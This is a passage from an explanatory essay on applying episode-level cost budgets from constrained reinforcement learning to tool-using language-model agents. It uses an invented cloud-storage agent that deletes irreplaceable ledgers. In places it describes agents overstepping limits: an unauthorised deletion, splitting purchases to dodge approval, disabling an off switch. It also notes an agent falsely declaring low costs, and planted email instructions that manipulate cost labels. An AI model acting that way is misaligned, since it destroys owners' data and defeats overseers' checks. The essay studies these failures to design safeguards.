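# Episode-level cost budgets for tool-using language model agents

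## Constrained reinforcement learning and the tool-using agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a budget, set before training, that limits how much cost the agent may add up in one attempt. Cost measures harm, risk or resource use, such as the steps a robot takes in a danger zone or the fuel a vehicle burns.

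Much of the modern work on constrained reinforcement learning used simulated robots. Many agents now in use are instead language models that run commands, call online services, send mail and spend money. It seems natural to want a budget on the harm or expense of each job they do. Whether the idea carries over to an agent working on a company's real files and accounts depends on what counts as cost and what counts as one attempt.

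### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written π, which gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one run from a start state to an end state, after which the environment resets.

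A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the same thing with costs and limits attached. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take the framework from a 1999 book by Altman. With a single cost, its parts are:

- S, the set of states, and A, the set of actions;
- P, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, together with a distribution of start states;
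- r, the reward function, which gives a number for each step;
- c, the cost function, which has the same form as the reward and gives a second number for each step;
- d, the budget.

The problem is then to find the policy that solves

```
maximise    J_R(π) = E[ r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T ]
subject to  J_C(π) = E[ c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_T ] ≤ d
```

where T is the number of steps in an episode and E is the average over all the episodes that policy π would produce. Achiam and Held's version sums over an endless run and discounts later steps by a factor γ just below 1. The version without discounting makes "a budget per episode" literal, and it is still in use: *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds up the cost along each run and asks that the expected total stay within d. A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can have several cost functions, each with a limit of its own.

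The E in the second line means that the budget applies to the expected cost. A policy whose episodes cost 0 half the time and 50 the other half therefore meets a budget of 25 exactly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, points out that an expected budget gives no guarantee for any single run. One stricter condition is the "anytime" constraint in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024), under which the running total may never exceed the budget.

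Keeping cost separate from reward, rather than treating harm as a negative reward, lets the designer set a limit on harm directly. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced a set of training environments of that name, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car can still profit despite crashing. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable rate of collisions, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

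Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that post, that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does not keep the agent within its limit during training. Safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A budget can be set at that point, but a weighted sum has no term that represents it.

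They also consider the objection that constraints may only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. They reply that a cost function, like a reward function, can come from human judgements rather than from a programmer. They also conjecture that a rule about what not to do will transfer between tasks better than a description of what to do. Their example is a rule against striking a human, which applies equally well to a robot that assembles widgets and one that assembles doodads. The point is fair, but the example is an easy one because striking a human looks much the same in any factory.

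### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a budget turns the limit into a price. The price per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and training repeats three steps:

1. Subtract λ times the cost from the reward, so that each step now earns r − λc.
2. Update the policy so that it earns more of this penalised reward.
3. Measure the average cost per episode and move the price: new λ = max(λ + η(J_C − d), 0), where η is a small step size.

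OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the formula in step 3. The formula raises λ when the average cost is above the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is under the budget. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls λ a learned price of constraint violation. Part of the method's appeal is that step 2 needs nothing new. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that any method for the unconstrained problem works if it trains on the penalised reward.

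Working through two updates by hand shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short route earns a reward of 30 but spends 60 steps in a danger zone, at a cost of 1 per step. The long route earns a reward of 20 and has a total cost of 10. The budget is 25, the penalty per unit of cost starts at 0.10, and η is 0.004. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the robot switches entirely to whichever route scores higher after the penalty.

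| Update | Price λ | Short route, 30 − 60λ | Long route, 20 − 10λ | Route taken | Average cost | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 24.0 | 19.0 | short | 60 | 0.10 + 0.004 × (60 − 25) = 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 15.6 | 17.6 | long | 10 | 0.24 + 0.004 × (10 − 25) = 0.18 |

At a price of 0.18 the short route scores 19.2 against 18.2 for the long route, and the robot goes back to it. The best policy within the budget is a mixture of the two. At a price of 0.20 both routes score 18, so the robot loses nothing by mixing them. If it takes the short route in three episodes out of ten, its average cost is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and it earns 23 on average, 3 more than on the long route alone. This satisfies the constraint on average cost, even though the robot spends 60 steps in the danger zone in every short-route episode, well over twice the budget.

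The oscillation in the toy example also occurs in real training, even though the policy changes more gradually there. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced it to the third step, the update of the Lagrange multiplier. Because the multiplier accumulates past excess, it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only once the cost has come back down. It then pushes the cost too low, falls, and lets the cost climb again. In one of their runs, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of phase. They turned the update into a PID controller by adding one term for the size of the current excess and another for how fast it is changing, which largely eliminated the oscillation.

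The method works better in theory than in practice. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites a proof that it reaches the best policy within the budget, in the limit of infinite data. Stooke and colleagues note that such proofs assume the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Results also depend on the weight's starting value and step size. According to OmniSafe, high values can leave the agent with little reward and low values can leave it over the limit, so users end up looking for a compromise by trial and error.

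### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, was an attempt to keep the agent near its limit at every stage of training. Instead of nudging a price over many rounds, CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update: among the policies close to the current one, find the best whose estimated cost is within d. They proved that the discounted cost of the next policy is then at most

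```
d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²
```

Here δ is the maximum distance the policy may move in one update, and ε measures how much, in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. The second term can be large. When γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, it is about 1,400 times ε. The bound also applies to an idealised update, which the working algorithm only approximates.

Ray and colleagues used Safety Gym to compare CPO with the Lagrangian method. In each environment, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is either Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, or Doggo, which has four legs. The things to avoid include hazards (circles marked on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. At every step, the simulator returns a reward and a separate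 cost, which is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, so a robot could do something unsafe in one step out of forty and stay within its budget.

They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The figures below are averages over the 18 environments that contain hazards, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

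| Algorithm | Reward per episode | Cost in excess of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

The Lagrangian versions removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward and more than half of the excess cost. The paper reported this reversal of the earlier result in CPO's favour even though one of its three authors, Achiam, had led the work on CPO. The comparison is limited because Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand, ran each experiment with three random seeds, and left out a failure predictor used in the 2017 system. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian scored a reward of 0.0, so the agent stayed close to its budget by getting nothing done. *Physical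 AI* still repeats the ranking, but warns that approximation and sampling errors can push even the average cost over the limit.

### The agent loop

Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. A special end token closes the episode. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model with a multiplier, much as Safety Gym trained robots. One learned model scores each answer for helpfulness, another scores it for harm, and the multiplier on harm rises when the average harm score exceeds a threshold d. In that work an episode is one written answer, and the cost is a judgement about its wording.

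InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a report on OpenAI's agent for writing software, describes all tool-using agents as a loop run by a harness, an ordinary program around the model. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. If it writes a call, the harness executes it and adds the result, called the observation, to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes again, until it produces a reply without a call.

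The text grows with every turn of the loop, but each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message and use up the window. The harness therefore has to manage the context, which late in a long job may not include everything that happened.

Researchers now routinely describe tool-using agents in the terms of reinforcement learning, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys the field on that basis. In *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), the state is the user's query plus the list of past actions and observations, and an action is either a tool call with its arguments or a piece of text. Other papers add that the agent sees only part of the true state. In *Expanding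 LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal and a first observation, writes out some reasoning, acts, and gets the next observation. It receives a reward only at the end, if the task succeeded. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) includes a memory in the definition, with a rule for updating it as the agent works.

Applying constrained reinforcement learning to tool-using agents can hide how much larger an action has become. Safety Gym's simplest robot has two motors, and an action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. A tool call has free-form arguments. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this makes the set of possible actions unbounded, and that the results of tool calls are partly random. Code execution is the extreme case, because its argument is a program that may delete one file or ten thousand, yet the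 harness lists it as one tool among several.

### A maintenance agent

This section and later ones use an invented example in which a company tells an agent to cut its monthly cloud storage bill. The agent has four tools: a shell that can run any command on a company machine; an interface to the cloud provider that can list, create, resize and delete storage; an email account; and a payment method.

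In a reasonable run, the agent might start by listing the company's disks and its 4,000 snapshots, which are copies of disks saved at an earlier time. It writes a script that sorts the snapshots by age and size. It emails the owners of the largest ones, waits an hour, and deletes everything more than a year old that nobody has claimed. It buys a year of storage in advance because the provider offers a discount. Then it tells the manager that the bill will fall by a third.

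The reward here is easy to define as the saving, but the cost is harder to define. The deleted snapshots include the only copy of some ledgers that the company's auditor will ask for in March, and their owner was on leave when the email came. The purchase saves money unless the company changes provider in the summer. Nothing in the agent's text distinguishes either action from the sensible ones around it.

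### What the simulator supplied for free

The Lagrangian method requires only a stream of episodes, each with a reward and a cost. This requirement was easy to meet in Safety Gym because the simulator provided four things that the maintenance agent lacks.

Constrained reinforcement learning first needs a cost signal. The hazards in Safety Gym are built into the simulation, so the simulator can detect at every step whether the robot is inside one. The cloud provider's interface reports that a deletion succeeded, but not whether the ledgers mattered, which nobody knows on the day of the deletion. A learned model of harm could score the agent's words, but the command that deletes the ledgers reads exactly like one that deletes a worthless snapshot.

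The end of an episode is also harder to define for a tool-using agent. A robot's run stopped after 1,000 steps, and the sum of its costs had 1,000 terms. The maintenance agent's loop stops when it sends its report, but the storage contract still has a year to run and the missing ledgers show up as a loss in March. If the agent keeps notes for its next job, the loop itself also continues in a sense.

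The simulator also reset the world between episodes, so a robot that knocked over a vase started the next episode with the damage undone. But the company's agent starts its second job in the world its first job left, where the snapshots are still missing and the contract is still in place.

Finally, the robots could fail as often as the method required. Point and Car trained for ten million steps, which is 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for ten times as many. A Point robot that averaged exactly its budget throughout training would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. A better penalty could not have prevented all of them because, as Ray and colleagues concede, standard methods have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Such failures usually don't matter in a simulator, but they would matter to a company training an agent on its only cloud account.

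In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected that simulators would fall short for problems centred on people and complex systems, and that training would move into the real world. Developers have since begun to build simulated environments for tool use as well. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains tool-calling agents in environments that a small language model generates as the agent acts. An agent can delete snapshots there without doing real harm, and the environment can be reset. However, the training objective is only the final reward of each run. To train the maintenance agent under a budget in such an environment, someone would first have to assign a cost to losing the ledgers.

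## Defining costs when the actions are open-ended

Safety Gym's cost function could fit on one line because the simulation contains only what its designers put there. A cost function for the maintenance agent would need a value for every command the agent might type, and nobody can list those commands in advance.

The text of a command doesn't determine its cost either. A command that deletes everything in the current directory does no harm in a folder of temporary files, but it destroys the customer database if run in the folder that holds it. Even the number of effects a script has may depend on a file of names that it reads only when it runs. Capable models do make these mistakes. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark that gives agents access to Microsoft's Azure cloud, reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during a task and that the deletion could not be undone.

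### Charging calls and charging effects

The simplest approach is to assign a cost to each tool call. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a call as a tool together with its arguments, and allows the cost of a run to be any function of what happened in it, including fees, delay and risk. A flat list of costs per tool ignores the arguments. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) fixes such a list before any learning: 0.06 for a file search, 0.08 for a web search, 0.10 for running code and 0.12 for asking the user a question. These values are sensible for delay and interruption, which is what the paper uses them for, but they would be perverse as measures of harm, because asking a manager about ledgers would cost more than running a script that deletes them.

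Assigning a cost to each call works better when a designer can list the possible decisions, which isn't possible for the maintenance agent's shell. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains a customer-service agent as a CMDP in which each turn contains some reasoning, a reply and a discrete decision, and it assigns the cost to the decision.

The alternative is to charge for effects at the boundary where the agent's programs meet the rest of the world: the file system, the network, the payment service and the mail server. The agent can delete a snapshot in unlimited ways, such as typing a command, writing a script or having another program do it, but every one of them has to send the cloud provider one of a few kinds of delete request. The request also specifies the actual target, which the script may not.

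| What the agent does | Charge per call | Events at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command that lists 4,000 snapshots | 0.10 | 4,000 records read, nothing changed |
| Runs a script that deletes 1,000 snapshots | 0.10 | 1,000 deletions, each with a snapshot's name |
| Asks the manager a question | 0.12 | 1 internal message |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) supports this choice by distinguishing changes to the agent's context and beliefs from changes to the outside world. Context and beliefs are data, so the harness can always undo changes to them by truncating the text, but changes to the outside world are only partly reversible. A bad plan that the agent drops before acting on it therefore doesn't need to count as harm, although the tokens and time it used can't be recovered and need to be measured separately.

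Effect-based charging requires a meter that covers every way the agent can act on outside systems, because an agent with a shell and a stored password can contact the provider without using the official tool. It also requires assigning a cost to each event, and the request alone may not contain enough information to do so. For example, a request to delete a snapshot does not show that the snapshot holds the only copy of the ledgers.

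Misleading advice is a harder test. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a colleague by email that all snapshots older than a year are duplicates and that she can safely delete hers. The boundary event is one short internal message, the same kind of event as an email with correct advice. The damage happens later, when she deletes her snapshots from her own account with her own permissions, so a meter on the agent doesn't record it.

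A fixed cost for each email would not fix this. *Under the Influence* (2026) measured how well language models perform a task when an advisor gives them malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10% of its baseline performance when merging code and 75% when navigating websites. The recipients were models rather than office workers, but the spread suggests the harm depends heavily on what the recipient is doing, which the sender's mail server cannot record. Effect-based charging still helps a little, because a program can hold the message at the boundary while someone checks it, but setting the cost would require reading the message and knowing whether it is true.

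### Forbidden-event counts

A simple way to price an effect is to charge 1 if the user did not authorise it and 0 if the user did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) works this out for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, its designers wrote down the set A of changes that the user had authorised, including a few bookkeeping changes. A program then extracts the set W of changes the agent actually made, ignoring reads, failed calls and calls that change nothing. What remains is the collateral damage:

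```
collateral damage = W \ A     (changes in W that are not in A)
```

If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting and it also cancels the whole series, the second cancellation is a change the user didn't request. The benchmark scores only whether there are any such changes, but the number of them would serve as a cost.

Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% contained an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where A is empty and any change before a clarifying question counts as a violation. On tasks without ambiguity, 4.1% of the successful runs still contained an unauthorised change.

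As the paper states, the count measures disobedience, not the severity of the result. If the manager authorised deleting any old snapshot that nobody claimed, deleting the ledgers costs 0. If the manager required each owner's consent, deleting the ledgers costs 1, and so does deleting an empty snapshot whose owner forgot to reply.

### Ordinal risk scores

A risk score at least separates mild actions from serious ones. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) scores tools by whether their effects are reversible, whether outsiders can observe them and whether they transfer anything of value. Its method, risk-aware causal gating, uses the scores to determine which tools an agent may see, but they could also serve as action costs in an episode budget.

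| Tier | Score | Rule | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Only reads, or affects only the agent's working state | Listing snapshots |
| Medium | 1 | Changes the user's data reversibly or with limited reach | Creating a disk |
| High | 4 | Irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfers value | Deleting a snapshot, sending an email, buying storage |

Two people labelled a registry of 100 tools with this rubric and settled disagreements by taking the higher score. They reasoned that too high a score only adds a check, while too low a score may expose a dangerous tool.

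The value 4 is less firmly grounded. Iyer and Suresh Babu call it the smallest integer that makes one high-risk step cost more than two medium ones, but 3 would do that too. They also argue that the exact value hardly matters, because their method only ranks plans and a separate weight can compensate. That argument doesn't carry over to a budget, because adding up scores assumes that the ratios between them are meaningful, and the tiers only put actions in order. With a limit of 8, the agent may delete two snapshots or create eight disks, and nobody has measured whether those are equally bad.

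A score for each tool also ignores the arguments, so a call costs 4 whether it targets a worthless snapshot or the ledgers. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their tiers miss sequences of actions that are dangerous only in combination. The shell is a particular problem because their rule for doubtful cases would assign a cost of 4 to every command, including one that lists files.

*POLAR* (2026) makes the score depend on how one could recover from the action. Its reversibility value φ runs from 0 to 1, where w is a weight set by whoever annotated the tool:

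- If another action exactly reverses the first, φ = w.
- If another action compensates for it, φ = w × (1 − the share of the value lost).
- If the action is reversible only within some bound, such as a time limit, φ = w while the bound holds and 0 afterwards.
- If the action uses something up irreversibly or has an external side effect, φ = 0.

If the weight w is 1, the charge for an action is 1 − φ, where φ is the fraction of the loss that can be recovered. If the provider keeps deleted snapshots for 14 days, the charge for deleting them is 0 while they can still be restored and 1 afterwards. A storage contract with an 80% refund has a charge of 0.2. This measures reversibility better than a fixed tier does, but it ignores how much the lost thing was worth.

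### Scores from a language-model judge

A language model can look at the particular job rather than the tool in general. In the design by Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, people first give each resource a risk score based on its importance to the business. A judge model then reads the agent's goal, works out which permissions the job needs, and combines the scores:

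```
R = max(risk of each resource in the plan)     or a weighted sum
```

The judge also outputs its uncertainty v, between 0 and 1. If either R or v exceeds its threshold, a person decides. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to change a firewall rule (risk 9.5 out of 10) and restore a database (risk 7.0). The judge outputs R = 9.5 and v = 0.75, which exceed the thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6, so the request goes to a security analyst. A routine sales summary, with R = 3.0 and v = 0.10, is approved automatically. These examples are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiments.

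Suppose the maintenance agent's company gives snapshot deletion a risk of 7 and internal email a risk of 3. The maximum is 7, which is below the threshold, whether the agent deletes one snapshot or a thousand. Taking the maximum is a cautious way to decide on a single request, but a budget needs costs that grow with the number of effects.

Fleming and colleagues warn that a judge may be confidently wrong and that an agent could word its request to manipulate the result. Missing facts are just as serious a problem. One of the baselines in *POLAR* is a critic that receives a tool's name and arguments and must answer with one word, reversible or irreversible. However capable the critic is, it cannot tell from a snapshot's name whether another copy exists. It could do better with access to the company's backup records, but much of the improvement would then come from the records.

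### Constraints learned from data

Instead of asking a judge each time, a designer can fit the cost function to examples. Chen and colleagues, who treated a written answer as an episode, trained their constraints on texts that carried only a safe or unsafe label. They represent each text by a list of numbers f, computed from a language model's internal activations, and learn several linear rules:

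```
φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k     for each constraint k
```

Chen and colleagues' method counts a text as safe if it satisfies every one of a set of constraints. The amount by which a text violates a constraint could serve as a cost. On three models, the method's test accuracy ranged from 84% to 91%. A neural network of the same size did better on all three, with 88% to 97%, but it does not produce separate constraints that a person can inspect.

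The method draws on a proof that safe demonstrations alone can be enough to identify some safe behaviour. Suppose one past job deleted 100 snapshots and sent no emails, another deleted none and sent 50 emails, and both were within the limits. If the unknown limits are linear in these two quantities, a job that deletes 50 snapshots and sends 25 emails must also be within them, because it is the average of those two jobs. A job that deletes 1,000 snapshots is outside the demonstrated range, so a cautious system would not treat it as safe.

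The proof depends on having the right features. If the data record how many snapshots each job deleted but not whether other copies existed, a job that deletes 50 sets of irreplaceable ledgers looks safe. Labels can mislead the model in a similar way, since anyone who reviewed the maintenance agent's work before March would probably have labelled it safe.

### Residual loss at a chosen quantile

The scores so far are in points of one kind or another. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, instead charge for residual loss, meaning what remains lost after all available compensation, recovery and revocation. Nobody knows this loss when the agent acts, so the charge is a quantile of its probability distribution:

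```
c_γ(e) = the smallest amount x for which P(L_e ≤ x) ≥ γ
```

Here e is the effect, L_e is its residual loss by the end of a chosen period, and γ is a confidence level such as 0.95. In finance, this quantity is called value-at-risk.

Suppose the maintenance agent's storage contract costs $60,000. There is a 90% chance that the company uses it in full and loses nothing, a 7% chance that it changes provider and loses $15,000 after reselling the rest, and a 3% chance that it finds no buyer and loses $45,000. The charge is $0 at γ = 0.90, $15,000 at 0.95, and $45,000 at 0.99. The average loss is $2,400.

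Mohammadi and Bindschaedler defend this definition by arguing that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a long-term contract cause very different losses. If each counts as one unit, the budget will be too loose for the contract or far too strict for the draft. Charging in dollars avoids this problem, and a manager can understand the charge without learning a scoring system.

The probability distribution is the weak point. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose starting with a cautious bound in the tool's specification, then correcting it using records of what people actually recovered. There are plenty of such records for purchases, but there may be few for rare events such as a company deleting its only set of ledgers.

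A quantile can also miss rare losses entirely. Suppose each old snapshot has a 1% chance of being the only copy of something worth $10,000. Deleting one has a 99% chance of causing no loss, so at γ = 0.95 the charge is $0. If each deletion is charged separately, the total for 1,000 deletions is also $0, although the expected loss is about ten irreplaceable copies, worth $100,000. If the risks are independent, the 95% quantile of the total loss for the batch is about $150,000.

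Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that value-at-risk for a sum can exceed the sum of the separate values. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 − γ of cases, avoids this problem. It comes to $2,000 for each snapshot here. But adding these charges gives $2 million for the batch, more than ten times what the batch is likely to cost even in a bad case, because the sum treats all the worst cases as though they happened together. It makes more sense to price the deletions as a group.

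### Side-effect measures

All these methods require someone to identify the harms, directly or through labels. Research on side effects in reinforcement learning tried to do without that by charging the agent for reducing what remains possible afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed this measure:

```
d = (1 / |S|) × Σ_s max( R(s'; s) − R(s_now; s), 0 )
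```

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never reach s. The state s' is a baseline for comparison, and the sum runs over all states. Suppose only ten future states matter to the company, and somebody opens the ledgers in two of them. If deleting the ledgers lowers the reachability of those two from 1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the cost is 0.2.

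Averaging over states corrected a fault in an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Under that measure, the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the agent could not put a box back exactly as it was, the older measure gave it no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, and the agent pushed it there.

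The baseline is as important as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that people make, and in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests it took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. It rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, then put the vase back, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both incentives in these tests.

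Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and charge it for changing how well it could pursue them:

```
penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) |
```

Q_i is the total reward the agent could still earn under goal i. Suppose the goals are to answer the auditor, restore last year's website and move to another provider, and that their Q values after doing nothing are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The deletion lowers the first to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The penalty is therefore 0.8, which is divided by the do-nothing total of 2.4 to make it comparable across situations, giving 0.33. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

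The goals do not have to be well chosen. In small grid environments, Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later used a single random goal in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, groups relative reachability and attainable utility in one family of measures.

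Either measure would be hard to use on the maintenance agent. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of theirs is intractable beyond grid environments, since it compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. An unweighted measure would also penalize deleting a worthless snapshot, as well as deleting the ledgers, because it removes every future in which somebody restores the snapshot. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, but this brings back much of the work that the measure was meant to avoid.

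*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scores from overseers, such as smaller models. This makes the penalty computable, but it is then based on the overseers' judgements about an action rather than a measurement of lost options.

### Splitting, omitted effects and delay

An agent can divide a large action into small ones. If purchases above $5,000 need approval, it could replace the $60,000 contract with thirteen smaller ones. A charge proportional to the value at risk gives the same total either way. On the 0, 1, 4 scale, the thirteen contracts are charged 52 instead of 4, which gives the agent a reason to combine its purchases into one commitment. A quantile can instead reward splitting, as when dividing the batch of snapshots reduced the charge from about $150,000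 to nothing. Whatever the formula, somebody should check it by comparing the charge for a whole job with the total for the same job done in pieces. If the two differ much, the meter needs to group related effects before charging for them.

A tool's schema, the formal description that an agent receives with it, also usually leaves out the tool's effects and lists only the arguments and the format of the result. A request to move a meeting may also send a notice to everyone invited, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes tasks in which those people work for other companies. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent proposals to put information about effects in the interface itself. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, each specification includes the class of effect, a bound on the loss and a way to recover. If the system cannot identify an effect, it assigns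 the highest cost among the classes the effect might belong to. Overestimating the cost is safer than underestimating it, but an agent that works mainly through a shell could use up its budget on harmless commands that nobody had classified.

Delayed effects are harder to account for. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes nothing but sets a rule that will remove all year-old snapshots in thirty days. If we compare the world just after this action with the world in which the agent did nothing, no snapshots are missing. When the snapshots disappear, the rule is already part of the baseline, so the comparison doesn't count their loss against any later action either.

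Turner and colleagues calculate how large the error can be when an agent disables its off switch one step before shutdown becomes inevitable. With their discount factor of 0.996, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down would give 250. They and Krakovna's group both address this by simulating the future with and without the action, which requires a model that can predict those futures.

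Some delayed harms also pass through other people's work. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes a compromised coding agent that puts hidden bugs into shared code, affecting anyone who later relies on it. No company could simulate all of these effects, but it can record an estimated cost at the time of the action and correct it when the loss becomes known. It has to choose how far ahead to estimate, because a thirty-day horizon would assign no cost to the ledgers missing in March.

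### Harms with no common unit

Lost money, lost records and unwanted messages to outsiders don't share an obvious unit. Just as a CMDP can have several costs, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow a charge to be a vector, with separate entries for harms such as financial loss, data loss and legal exposure. For the maintenance agent, the vector might look like this:

| Action | Money at risk | Expected irreplaceable records lost | Outsiders contacted |
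|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a year of storage | $15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 1,000 unclaimed snapshots | $0 | 10 | 0 |
| Email a former employee about her files | $0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Budget** | **$20,000** | **2** | **5** |

The deletion exceeds the second limit, no matter how little the agent has spent elsewhere. If the company instead converts everything to dollars, at $1,000 per record and $100 per outsider, the three limits become a single budget of $22,500. If the agent buys no storage, the deletion costs $10,000 and is well within this budget, because the unused allowance for purchases can now be applied to lost records.

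Separate limits prevent that exchange, but they require more decisions, and the agent has to stop or ask for help as soon as its next action would break any one of them. Someone still has to compare the harms. A manager who accepts two lost records and $20,000 at risk has in a sense compared them, but does so before the job starts and doesn't give the agent a rate for trading one for the other.

### Who sets the price

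The agent should not set the costs of its own actions. If it is rewarded for savings and penalised for cost, training will favour anything that lowers the declared cost, including false declarations. An attacker could also lower the declared cost by planting instructions in an email that the agent reads. Even an honest agent usually lacks the facts it needs to assign costs. The maintenance agent, for example, had no information showing what the ledgers were worth.

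Mohammadi and Bindschaedler put pricing in a system below the agent. A trusted registry works out the type of each effect from the tool's identity, its signed specification and the request itself, and later checks the result against a receipt. The agent can propose a nonrefundable payment but cannot label it refundable. In their simulated fleet of purchasing agents, such false labels alone pushed losses over the limit in most runs. Iyer and Suresh Babu apply a similar rule to approvals. The fact that unlocks a risky tool must come from a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, not from the text of a retrieved message.

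As Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out, this shifts trust to whoever writes and audits the specifications. Those people have their own interests. A tool's vendor knows what the tool does but gains when agents use it freely. The company that runs the agent knows what its own data are worth but has less reason to assign a high cost to harm to outsiders. It would be reasonable for the vendor to describe the tool's effects, the owner of each resource to set the cost of losing it, and someone with no stake in the job to check both. In the ledger example, the finance department was the owner and could have set that cost when it first saved the ledgers.

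## What it means to stay within a budget

Once every action has a charge, the charges for one job add up to a total cost, C. The total varies between runs of the same job because the model's choices and the results of its tool calls are partly random. To keep C within a limit d, a designer therefore has to decide how to treat unlucky runs, and whether the limit applies only to the final total or at every moment. Researchers use at least five versions of the requirement:

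```
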